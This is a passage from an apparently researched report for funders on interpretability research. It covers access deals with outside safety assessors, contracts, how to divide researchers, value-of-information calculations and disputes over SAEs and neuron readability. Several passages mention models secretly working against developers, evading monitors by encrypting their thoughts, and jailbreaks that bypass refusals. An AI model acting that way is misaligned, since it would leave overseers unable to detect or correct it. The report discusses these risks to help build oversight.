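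The other three organisations have narrower questions but will publish more of their findings. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this covers less than METR had proposed.

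Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception. They can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts, and use at least one unreleased OpenAI model. The list of permitted material doesn't include activations or weights, so this is mostly a study of behaviour. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. A follow-up with broader access is planned for early 2027.

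Within about two months of Altman's promise, OpenAI had signed agreements with credible organisations, but they got less access than he had offered. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. This fits OpenAI's own descriptions, in which it promises conversations with researchers only to Apollo and Transluce. The company replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

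Time may matter as much as access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days in total at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A short visit would probably hurt interpretability work more, because outsiders have to learn how a company's models and software work before they can experiment on them.

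### Fellowships and mentoring

People can carry knowledge between institutions without taking a model with them. A student who has spent three months with a lab researcher knows things that papers rarely mention, such as which problems the lab's staff worry about and which published methods they have given up on.

The mentoring programme MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers, including Nanda, usually for about three months. Hua's team did its project through MATS, as did Venhoff and Arcuschin. In both cases the mentor supplied experience, and because the projects used open-weight models, nobody had to negotiate access to private weights.

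Labs run fellowships of their own. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to work for several months on projects that its researchers supervise, and it has produced work that everyone can use, including the circuit-tracing library. Goodfire announced an interpretability fellowship in October 2025. Labs also recruit through these programmes. Anthropic has said that over 40% of its first group of fellows later joined the company full-time. That is good for the fellows and may be good for safety, but a university that sends its best student to a lab for four months may lose that student.

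Trišović and Sivaloganathan provide some indirect evidence that personal ties matter. In their study, scientific papers with at least one industry author were more likely to modify or build on an AI model, even after allowing for the funding the papers acknowledged. The researchers think corporate collaborators may bring skills and contacts that money alone doesn't. The link could also run the other way, because scientists who already plan ambitious modelling work may look for industry partners. The link was concentrated in computer science and in collaborations within richer countries.

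A funder who wants people to move in both directions could pay for visits after which researchers return to their own institutions. For example, a grant could cover six months at a lab and the following year back at the university, with the second part guaranteed in advance. It could also pay a lab researcher to spend a term supervising students.

### A contract that separates the science from the business

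A professor who wants to work with a company's private data usually needs a contract, and negotiating it can take longer than the first experiments. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, describe a project to build an AI negotiator from millions of real bargaining conversations on an online marketplace. Lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts of the contract over several months. An early draft would have given the company all the results, reports, software and methods from the research.

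The researchers eventually wrote the central definition themselves and now propose it as a template. It divides a collaboration's products at the boundary between "pre-training" and "post-training". These terms usually refer to two stages in making a language model, but here they mean before and after a model has learned from the company's private data. The university owns the designs, training code, benchmarks and untrained models, and must release them. Models trained only on public or synthetic data also count as science. The company owns any weights trained on its private data, even if a professor designed the network.

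The university keeps a narrow licence to test those weights and publish what it finds. In the original agreement, the company had 30 days to check a paper for private information and could ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the work might be patentable. It could not block a paper by calling the agreed science confidential.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that technology companies already follow this rule with their own researchers. They cite AlphaGo, GPT-3 and PaLM, for which the companies published the methods but kept the weights. But these examples predate GPT-4. OpenAI refused to disclose that model's architecture in 2023, citing competition as one reason, so a frontier lab may consider a design at least as sensitive as the weights.

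The template also fits interpretability awkwardly, because the object of study is the trained model. Suppose a university trains an SAE on Claude's activations, using only public text. Claude was trained on Anthropic's private data, so the SAE depends on that data indirectly, and by the template's logic it probably belongs to the company. The university owns the training code, which may be the least interesting part of the project.

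The hard cases are findings such as a list of features, a circuit diagram, or the rate at which a monitor missed deception. The original contract counted "data-free visual exhibits" as science, but a circuit diagram from a private model might not qualify. An interpretability contract would need to list each of these products and specify which ones the university can publish. The researchers' broader advice still applies, since only someone who knows what an SAE is can write that list. One successful contract with a marketplace is weak evidence that the template would work with a frontier lab, but adapting it should be quicker than writing a new contract from scratch.

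### What the outsiders give up

All these exchanges leave outsiders dependent on someone else's decisions, though to very different degrees. Nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. NDIF could lose its funding or drop a model, but researchers could then try to run the same experiment on other hardware. Someone working inside a lab may lose all access on their last day, including access to the tools needed to check their own results. A company can also silently restrict what outsiders can do with a model they still seem to have, as Anthropic planned to do with Claude Fable 5.

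Confidentiality is a larger problem for work inside labs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other private information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the public may know least about those models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but doesn't have to share them.

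Apollo agreed not to publish anything it learned only from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also has to approve in advance which employees Apollo can speak to freely. According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the structure would make problems easy to hide. OpenAI ostensibly fired them over how they shared information with outside collaborators, and Mowshowitz adds that their dismissal may discourage other employees from talking. The three researchers are hardly neutral, but they know better than most outsiders what an assessor would miss.

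Some secrecy is reasonable. An assessor who publishes a working way around a safeguard could cause real harm, and a company that expects every private detail to leak won't let anyone in. But a company that can keep details secret may also be able to hide bad results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and assessors find such a flaw 70% of the time and never raise false alarms. If they can always publish, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 7%. If the company can turn half of the bad reports into clean ones, a clean report lowers it only to 14%. If it can turn all of them into clean ones, the chance stays at 20% and the report is worthless. An honest assessor doesn't solve this problem, because readers can't tell which reports the company changed.

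Companies may also choose partners who won't cause trouble. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds for screening, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic. OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked Apollo, METR and Transluce for leniency. METR had helped investigate OpenAI's worst known incident, and Mowshowitz, who criticises the terms at length, calls all four organisations good picks.

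Goodfire has more complicated interests. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to the startup several times as OpenAI's staff tried to understand the summer's security breaches. An OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation in February, but its managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, owns part of Goodfire. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among the investors in that round, and IT之家 reports that it invested $1 million, or 2% of the total.

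The investment is probably too small to matter much. Goodfire has a stronger reason to be careful about what it says in public, because it hopes for more business from OpenAI and other labs. That doesn't mean its researchers will hide anything, and refusing the offer left them freer than they would have been as employees. But a funder who wants an independent assessment of OpenAI's models should pay someone who doesn't sell to OpenAI.

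### Questions to ask before signing

A funder, university or nonprofit can judge most agreements with a few questions.

- Can the researchers publish negative results? The company should be able to ask for changes only for stated reasons, such as security, and never because a finding is embarrassing.
- If the company refuses access or removes evidence, can the researchers say so and explain how it affected their conclusions?
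- Does the agreement name the models, saved versions and data, and say whether researchers can record and change activations?
- Who chooses the researchers, and on what grounds can the company reject one?
- Who pays, and does anyone on the team hope to sell to the company, work for it or be bought by it?
- How long does access last, how much notice must the company give before ending it, and what can the researchers keep?
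- Who settles disputes, and does that person answer to the managers whose product is under review?
- What will people outside the agreement be able to use or check afterwards?

Transluce has fairly good terms. It controls the text of its report, will list which requests OpenAI refused, takes no payment, and can bring disputes to the board's safety committee. The weak points are the six-week limit and the ban on publishing about internal models. Apollo's agreement has the best protection for negative results, since OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's public statements leave most of these questions open. Those gaps matter a great deal if anyone wants to cite the work as evidence that OpenAI's models are safe, but less if the aim is to help OpenAI fix them.

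A project on open-weight models avoids most of the list. If a university can answer its question with Gemma 3 and a downloaded SAE, it should do that before spending months negotiating access to Claude or GPT. A lab that wants outside help can make this easier by building a small public version of its problem, such as an open-weight model deliberately trained to misbehave in the same way. It then needs to bring in outsiders only to check whether their solution works on the private model.

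## Setting the field's shares by diversification

Comparative advantage helps a funder decide which institution should take on the next piece of ambitious work, but not how much ambitious work the field needs. For decades, philosophers of science have studied how a field should divide its researchers between approaches, and several argue that some should work on the less promising one. By that argument, some interpretability researchers should do ambitious work even if pragmatic work is more likely to succeed.

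### Kitcher's model

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that the photographs offer a better chance, so every chemist uses them. If the structure can be found only by building toy models, nobody finds it. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if a few had built toy models.

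Kitcher also gives a real example from the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks science was better off because they did.

In the model, each approach has a return function, which gives its probability of success when *n* people work on it. One version is

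*p*(*n*) = *c*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *c* is the highest probability the approach can reach, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The first person adds the most and each later one adds less. The funder should therefore put the next person wherever they raise the group's chance of success most, and once the better approach is crowded, that may be the worse one.

In Kitcher's simplest case, both approaches have the same *k* and can't both succeed. With *N* researchers, the group should split between them whenever ln *c*₁ − ln *c*₂ is less than *kN*. If *k* is 1/20 and *N* is 100, *kN* is 5, so everyone should work on the better approach only if its ceiling is at least 148 times the other's.

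### Dividing 100 researchers

Suppose the field has 100 interpretability researchers, and *n* of them do ambitious work. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The chances of success are

ambitious: *A* = 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/40))

pragmatic: *P* = 0.8(1 − e^(−(100 − *n*)/20))

Ambitious work can never have more than a 30% chance of success, and that chance rises slowly as researchers are added. The first researcher would raise the chance of success by 0.7 percentage points in ambitious work or 3.9 points in pragmatic work.

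The best split depends on what the successes are worth together. If they are equally valuable and their values add, the funder should maximise *A* + *P*. At the best split, the next person would add the same amount on either side:

(0.3/40)e^(−*n*/40) = (0.8/20)e^(−(100 − *n*)/20)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives an *n* of about 44.

If either success is enough, a second one adds nothing. When the two chances are independent, the funder should maximise 1 − (1 − *A*)(1 − *P*), and each side's contribution counts only when the other side fails:

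(0.3/40)e^(−*n*/40) × (1 − *P*) = (0.8/20)e^(−(100 − *n*)/20) × (1 − *A*)

Pragmatic work usually succeeds, so an ambitious success is often redundant, and the best *n* falls to about 26.

| Researchers on ambitious work | Chance of ambitious success | Chance of pragmatic success | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.5% | 0.79 | 79.5% |
| 26 | 14.3% | 78.0% | 0.92 | 81.2% |
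| 44 | 20.0% | 75.1% | 0.95 | 80.1% |
| 50 | 21.4% | 73.4% | 0.95 | 79.1% |
| 100 | 27.5% | 0% | 0.28 | 27.5% |

If success in either approach is enough, diversifying gains less than two percentage points, and an even split does slightly worse than assigning everyone to pragmatic work. If the values of the two successes add, diversifying is worth much more, and shares of 44% and 50% do about equally well.

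So the funder should worry less about the exact split than about whether success in ambitious interpretability would provide something that success in pragmatic interpretability can't. Gao thinks it would, because an explanation of why a safety method works could still apply to later models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks AGI can go well without near-complete reverse engineering, which is closer to the view that pragmatic success is enough.

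### Changing the assumptions

Pessimism about ambitious work matters more when either success is enough than when the values add. If the highest possible chance that ambitious work succeeds is 10% instead of 30%, the best number of researchers doing it falls from 26 to about nine in the first case, and from 44 to 30 in the second.

The best split also depends on the size of the field. When the values add, a field of 33 people should do no ambitious work, a field of 50 should assign 11 people to it, and a field of 200 should assign 111. The ambitious share rises because the first people should go to pragmatic work, where returns diminish as more join. In its interview with Nanda, 80,000 Hours estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. Such growth is a reason to raise the ambitious share even if nobody has become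 more optimistic about ambitious work.

But pragmatic work may also be able to absorb more people than it used to, because models now misbehave in more ways worth studying. If it could absorb twice as many before its returns fell by the same proportion, the best number of people to have on ambitious work in a field of 100 would drop from 44 to 30.

Some projects achieve almost nothing until they have enough people. Kitcher's second return function represents this with a curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. Suppose ambitious work follows this curve and reaches its full 30% chance of success with 40 people. The first person adds less than 0.06 percentage points, while the twentieth adds 1.1. A funder who places 100 people one at a time, always where the next person helps most, will put the first 86 on pragmatic work and the last 14 on ambitious work, although the best number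 for ambitious work is 38.

A funder has to compare whole teams when a project needs a large team from the beginning. Training a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 probably does, whereas one mathematician can make progress on a tiny network.

### Why researchers may not divide themselves well

Most researchers choose which side to work on, so their incentives matter. Kitcher considers scientists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. He shows that such scientists can end up close to the best split, and do better than high-minded ones who all choose the most promising method.

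This doesn't happen in the 100-researcher example if each approach has its own prize of equal size. If everyone does pragmatic work, each person has a 0.79% chance of winning. The first to switch to ambitious work would have a 0.74% chance, so nobody switches. The prize for ambitious success would have to be roughly three times as large to attract about 44 people. A funder who relies on researchers' ambition to divide the field therefore has to check that the rewards for the neglected approach are large enough.

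In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens studies the rule that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He explains it as a way to allocate effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. That makes sense when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little.

Diversification makes less sense for much of interpretability, where repeating work is useful. If a second team independently reaches the same explanation of a circuit as the first, or fails to reproduce it, other researchers learn whether to trust that explanation. The second team gets little credit, so too few people will do this work unless someone funds it.

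Moving whole teams can help when a project needs many people. In Kitcher's model, one person who leaves the popular method may achieve nothing, but a laboratory director who brings the whole staff can make the other method worthwhile. Two interpretability teams have made such a move, first at DeepMind and then at Anthropic, but both moved towards pragmatic work. If both were responding to the same events, their agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be.

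### When sharing ends diversity too early

Researchers may also agree too soon because they see the same evidence. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses computer simulations to show that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but such communities take longer to agree.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who can prescribe an old drug or a new one. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors know only that the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor prescribes their preferred drug to a batch of patients, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

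If a new drug is better but chance results convince every doctor that it is worse, they all stop prescribing it and produce no further evidence that could correct the mistake. This is more likely when all the doctors share results, because they all see the same misleading evidence at once. If they form a ring in which each hears from only two others, someone is more likely to keep prescribing the new drug until its advantage shows.

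The field could also have abandoned sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after their poor scores on AxBench. If every team had done so, nobody would have found that choosing better features closes much of the gap with other methods.

Rosenstock and her co-authors repeated Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of parameter values, running each setting at least 10,000 times. Limited communication improved accuracy only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a tiny difference between the options. When learning was easier, limited communication only slowed the researchers down.

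Parts of interpretability probably have few researchers and small experiments, but that is a poor reason to hide results, since a funder can pay for larger experiments instead. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many ways of improving group decisions work by preserving different solutions while the group looks for agreement. These include limited communication and people's reluctance to change what they are doing. A five-year grant could have the same effect as that reluctance without keeping results secret.

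### How far to trust the models

Nobody knows the return functions for interpretability, so 44 and 26 are illustrations, not recommendations. Kitcher replies to this kind of objection that scientists already have a rough sense of when too many or too few people use a method, and that the probabilities only make such judgements exact. That is a fair point, but two experts whose rough judgements differ will get very different splits from the same equations.

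Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, object that models like those of Kitcher and Strevens suit races to a single goal, such as finding the structure of DNA. In most science, one group's discovery gives other groups something new to study. Weisberg and Muldoon represent a research topic as a landscape, where each position is a way of studying the topic and its height is how significant the results would be. Simulated scientists explore it knowing only what they or others have already found.

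In a model where scientists search a landscape of possible research approaches, those who followed earlier discoveries did worse than those who ignored one another. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had already tried, did far better than both groups, and adding some mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive. This model fits interpretability better than a race does, because interpretability researchers mostly make partial discoveries that others build on. But the landscape is deliberately simple, so the model is weak evidence about how many mavericks a real field should fund.

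Kitcher also treats researchers as interchangeable and their number as fixed, and acknowledges that both are simplifications. In practice, a theorist may be little help on an audit, and an interpretability researcher could leave for another part of AI safety. So a funder should also ask whether the next person would do more good outside interpretability.

### Several institutions can make the same bet

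The calculation for 100 researchers assumed that ambitious and pragmatic work fail independently. A field with many institutions can look diversified even if most of them depend on the same thing.

Suppose three institutions each have a 40% chance of solving a problem (these numbers are invented too). If their chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose all three rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each succeeds 80% of the time if it is true and never if it is false. Each institution still has a 40% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to just under 50%. A fourth institution like them would add only 0.3 percentage points. A team with only a 10% chance of success would add 5 points if it didn't need the assumption.

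Much ambitious work assumes that a trained dictionary can split a model's activations into meaningful features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to SAEs, have similar strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's circuit tracing, EleutherAI's transcoders and DeepMind's Gemma Scope could therefore disappoint for the same reason, even though they come from three organisations. Some other approaches on Gao's list in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, such as splitting up a network's weights or developing a theory of how models generalise, might work even if dictionaries fail.

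A shared base model creates a similar problem. Most of the work on AxBench used Gemma 2, so the field would gain more if the next group repeated it on another model family than if that group also used Gemma.

Pragmatic methods can also fail together, because many of them look for warning signs in a model's reasoning or activations, and a model might learn to hide those signs. A commenter on Gao's post warned that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts.

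Nanda told 80,000 Hours that developers need "a portfolio of different things" to become more confident that their systems are safe. A portfolio helps only if its methods fail in different circumstances, and he described some evidence that they can from his team's study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing, but it still represented the request as harmful, and a simple probe could detect this. Nanda cautioned that probes may look more robust than they are because people have had far more practice breaking refusals than breaking probes.

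Nearly all of this research also assumes that future AI will resemble today's language models. The DeepMind team concedes that anyone who expects very different systems should be less enthusiastic about almost all empirical safety work, though it thinks the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to today's models if they arrive soon. A funder who doubts that resemblance should support some work that doesn't depend on the details of language models, and shouldn't expect to get it by adding another lab.

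### One bet among several, but how large?

DeepMind's team called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several", meaning that it shouldn't be the dominant approach. Similarly, the team still considered SAEs useful but gave them lower priority, because they didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. It also advises researchers to choose less explored topics, where more easy discoveries are left, which is the same idea as Kitcher's falling returns.

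Some people who doubt that complete understanding is possible still want to fund the attempt. The commenter who questioned Gao's goal wanted most of the ambitious agendas in the field's portfolio because they seemed especially likely to give researchers new abilities, and many seemed more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. The second reason matters for diversification because it suggests that some ambitious work could remain useful after a change that made many current methods useless.

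In a comment on DeepMind's post, a long-standing sceptic of interpretability complained that the ambitious approach had dominated for years, partly because people admired Chris Olah too much. If he is right, the field made the mistake that Kitcher and Zollman describe. But this is one critic's view, and he noted that many readers disagreed.

Even for someone who accepts all these arguments, what the next researcher should do depends on what everyone else is doing now. In the example where values add, suppose 70 of the 100 researchers already do ambitious work. The next person would then add about seven times as much by doing pragmatic work as by doing ambitious work. If only 20 do ambitious work, the next person would add about six times as much by doing ambitious work as by doing pragmatic work. Two advisers who agree about every probability could therefore give opposite advice if they count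 the field differently.

Ambitious researchers are hard to count partly because people define ambitious work differently. The DeepMind team couldn't tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded. It doesn't count SAE research as reverse engineering, because SAEs have too much error and describe what a model represents, not how it computes. A funder could therefore find that the field has too many ambitious researchers if they count those working on SAEs, or too few if they use DeepMind's definition.

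Anthropic's team has moved towards pragmatic work since DeepMind's team called for more of it, so that advice may be out of date even if it was right at the time. Before repeating it, a funder should add up the researcher-years and computing budgets for each task, and note which projects depend on the same model or assumption.

### What a funder's call can and can't settle

Funders' public calls tend to list topics without setting a share for each. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The call's 21 research areas included ambitious interpretability work, such as finding how models represent features, building toy models and designing more transparent architectures. They also included pragmatic work, such as monitoring activations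 and applying interpretability techniques to practical problems.

With a list like this, the final split depends on who applies and which proposals the reviewers like. If 60 good proposals involve SAEs and three involve theory, choosing the best ones individually will probably produce a portfolio of mostly SAE work, even if the funder wanted variety. Open Philanthropy's call also came before the two labs announced their changes of direction, so it is a poor guide to what the field lacks today.

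A funder could correct for this by holding back, say, a fifth of the budget during the first round. It could then sort the accepted projects by task, base model and main assumption, and spend the reserved money on good proposals that fill the gaps.

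## Deciding what to test first: the value of information

Holding back part of a budget helps only if the funder learns something useful before spending it. Almost any interpretability study would teach a foundation something, but most would not change its grants. A test has value for a decision only if at least one possible result would change that decision. Economists call the expected improvement from making a better-informed decision the value of information, and a funder can estimate it before anyone runs the test.

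### Two pilots for the same programme

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foundation is considering an ambitious programme that costs 25, has a 20% chance of working, and is worth 100 if it does. The cost stands for what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Funding the programme outright has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 25 = −5, so the foundation should turn it down.

If the foundation could learn for certain whether the programme would work, it would fund it only in the 20% of cases where it does, gaining 100 − 25 = 75. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2 × 75 = 15. No real test can be worth more, so the foundation can reject a study that costs 20 without reading the details.

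Real pilot studies sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose a strong pilot passes 80% of programmes that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't, while a weak pilot passes 50% and 40%, respectively.

| Step | Strong pilot | Weak pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Programme works and passes | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Programme doesn't work but passes | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Chance of a pass | 0.32 | 0.42 |
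| Chance that it works, after a pass | 0.16 / 0.32 = 50% | 0.10 / 0.42 = 24% |
| Value of funding it after a pass | 50 − 25 = 25 | 23.8 − 25 = −1.2 |
| Chance that it works, after a fail | 0.04 / 0.68 = 6% | 0.10 / 0.58 = 17% |
| Value of the pilot | 0.32 × 25 = 8 | 0 |

The foundation should fund the programme only if it passes the strong pilot, and should be willing to pay up to 8 for that pilot. The pilot is worth 7 less than perfect information because it makes errors. It rejects a good programme 4% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.04 × 75 = 3, and passes a bad one 16% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.16 × 25 = 4.

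Good programmes also pass the weak pilot more often than bad ones do, so the result carries some information. But a pass raises the chance of success only to 24%, and the foundation needs 25% to break even. It would decline whether the programme passed or failed, so the pilot is worth nothing to it.

This is quicker to check with odds. Raising a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to 25% (1 to 3) requires a pass to be at least a third more likely from a good programme than from a bad one. The strong pilot's ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, while the weak pilot's is 50 to 40, or 1.25.

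A test's value also depends on what the funder already believes. With these costs, the strong pilot can change a funder's decision only if their starting estimate is between about 8% and 57%. Funders below that range would decline even after a pass, and those above it would go ahead even after a fail. For the weak pilot, the range is only about 21% to 29%. Two foundations can therefore agree on a test's accuracy and still reasonably disagree about whether to pay for it.

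### Reconstruction error as a weak test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without a test that could have given it reason to stop. It judged SAEs by reconstruction error, the gap between a model's activations and the SAE's version of them. Allowing more active features reduces this error but makes the result harder to interpret, so researchers considered an SAE better if it had a lower error with the same number of active features.

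Nobody knew how low the error had to be. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a more meaningful scale based on computing power. He estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the version produced by one of the best SAEs of the time usually made the model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Anyone studying circuits would need SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

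Bushnaq thought many people outside the field hadn't noticed because papers reported prediction loss on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, though the first is much worse. His estimate was rough because it relied on extrapolating how loss falls as training grows. Gao basically agreed and suggested also scoring how well people could explain each feature. Nanda found the conversion to computing power difficult in practice and replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". He still guessed that SAEs could be useful.

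Probably no reconstruction score would have made the team give up on SAEs, because even a bad score was a reason to design a better SAE. Suppose scores had a 90% chance of improving if SAEs were going to help with safety and an 85% chance if they weren't (invented numbers). Someone who thought SAEs had a 50% chance of helping would then raise that to only 51% after seeing scores improve.

The practical tasks were much better tests because SAEs could fail them. On unfamiliar data, for example, SAEs mostly failed to beat an ordinary probe. If useful SAEs would beat the probe 70% of the time and useless ones 20% (these figures are also invented), a loss lowers the estimated probability that SAEs are useful from 50% to 27%.

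After these results the team cut back its SAE research. The comparison with probes needed little compute, since by the earlier estimates a modest SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 43 GPU-hours to train and a probe takes minutes. Someone could have run a small version of it before the field spent a year on reconstruction scores.

### SAEs for discovery

A classifier test measures how well SAEs find something that a researcher can already describe. Neither this test nor AxBench gives much information about audits, where nobody knows what to look for. The hidden-goal competition and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit are better evidence of how useful SAEs are in audits, and SAEs helped in both.

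SAEs may also find things in networks that people have already studied closely. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of an image-recognition model that researchers had spent years trying to reverse engineer. As its title suggests, it looked for curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron work had missed.

An SAE's findings are tentative, though, and somebody has to check them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that teams that mapped the same AI reported different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

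A funder has good reason to stop paying for SAE-based monitors of known concepts, unless a new design beats a probe. Whether to fund SAEs for audits is a separate decision, and the useful test is to hide behaviours in several models and see whether auditors with an SAE find more of them than auditors with the same amount of time and only simple tools.

### The claim that neurons are already readable

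Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons looked too tangled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence and can study most neurons directly. If he is right, ambitious work could be a much better investment than it was a year ago.

His first example is a neuron in InceptionV1, the same image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He and other researchers treated it as a classic case of a neuron with unrelated functions. He now thinks it detects a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

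A reinterpretation like this could be wishful thinking, but Cammarata also ran an experiment. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer made sense. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to pack unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have done this the most. Instead, he found that they had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

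The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. This way of counting makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

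The audit also depends on how much weight the researcher gives to weak activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that if he counts only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in some smaller samples are free of arbitrary mixtures. His tool also makes mistakes. For example, it missed that the Titanic neuron often signals that "boat" comes next, because it looked only at the text before each activation. He thinks a single score isn't very important, and gave one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

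He explains most of the remaining mixtures as recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related patterns during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Mowshowitz quotes another example, a neuron that responded to "pr" and to strings of encoded text from web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

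### What the critics dispute

The explanation of the "pr" neuron is satisfying, but an investigator who keeps looking until a mixture makes sense will rarely report an arbitrary one. Nanda's main complaint is similar. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose, that several of its examples still look mixed to him, and that he doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. *NeuronScope* (2026), written before the essay, warns that forcing one description on a neuron with several functions produces vague generalisations.

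A larger sample wouldn't settle this. In the audit of GPT-2 XL, about 70% of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points. Two auditors with different definitions could disagree by much more than that about the same neurons.

Other critics accept that many neurons may be readable but doubt that this helps researchers much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Potts called the post little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

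Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. ARC's researchers could describe several neurons in their 432-weight network but couldn't derive its accuracy from its weights. For a much larger network, a complete list of what the neurons respond to would still leave that derivation to be done.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* helps separate the two questions. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron fires for several unrelated concepts. Superposition, in which features overlap, is one explanation of it. Neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, so Cammarata could be right that superposition doesn't explain the cat and car neuron. But even if each neuron fired for a single concept, that wouldn't rule out combinations of neurons carrying further meanings, which is Nanda's worry.

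### The follow-up studies

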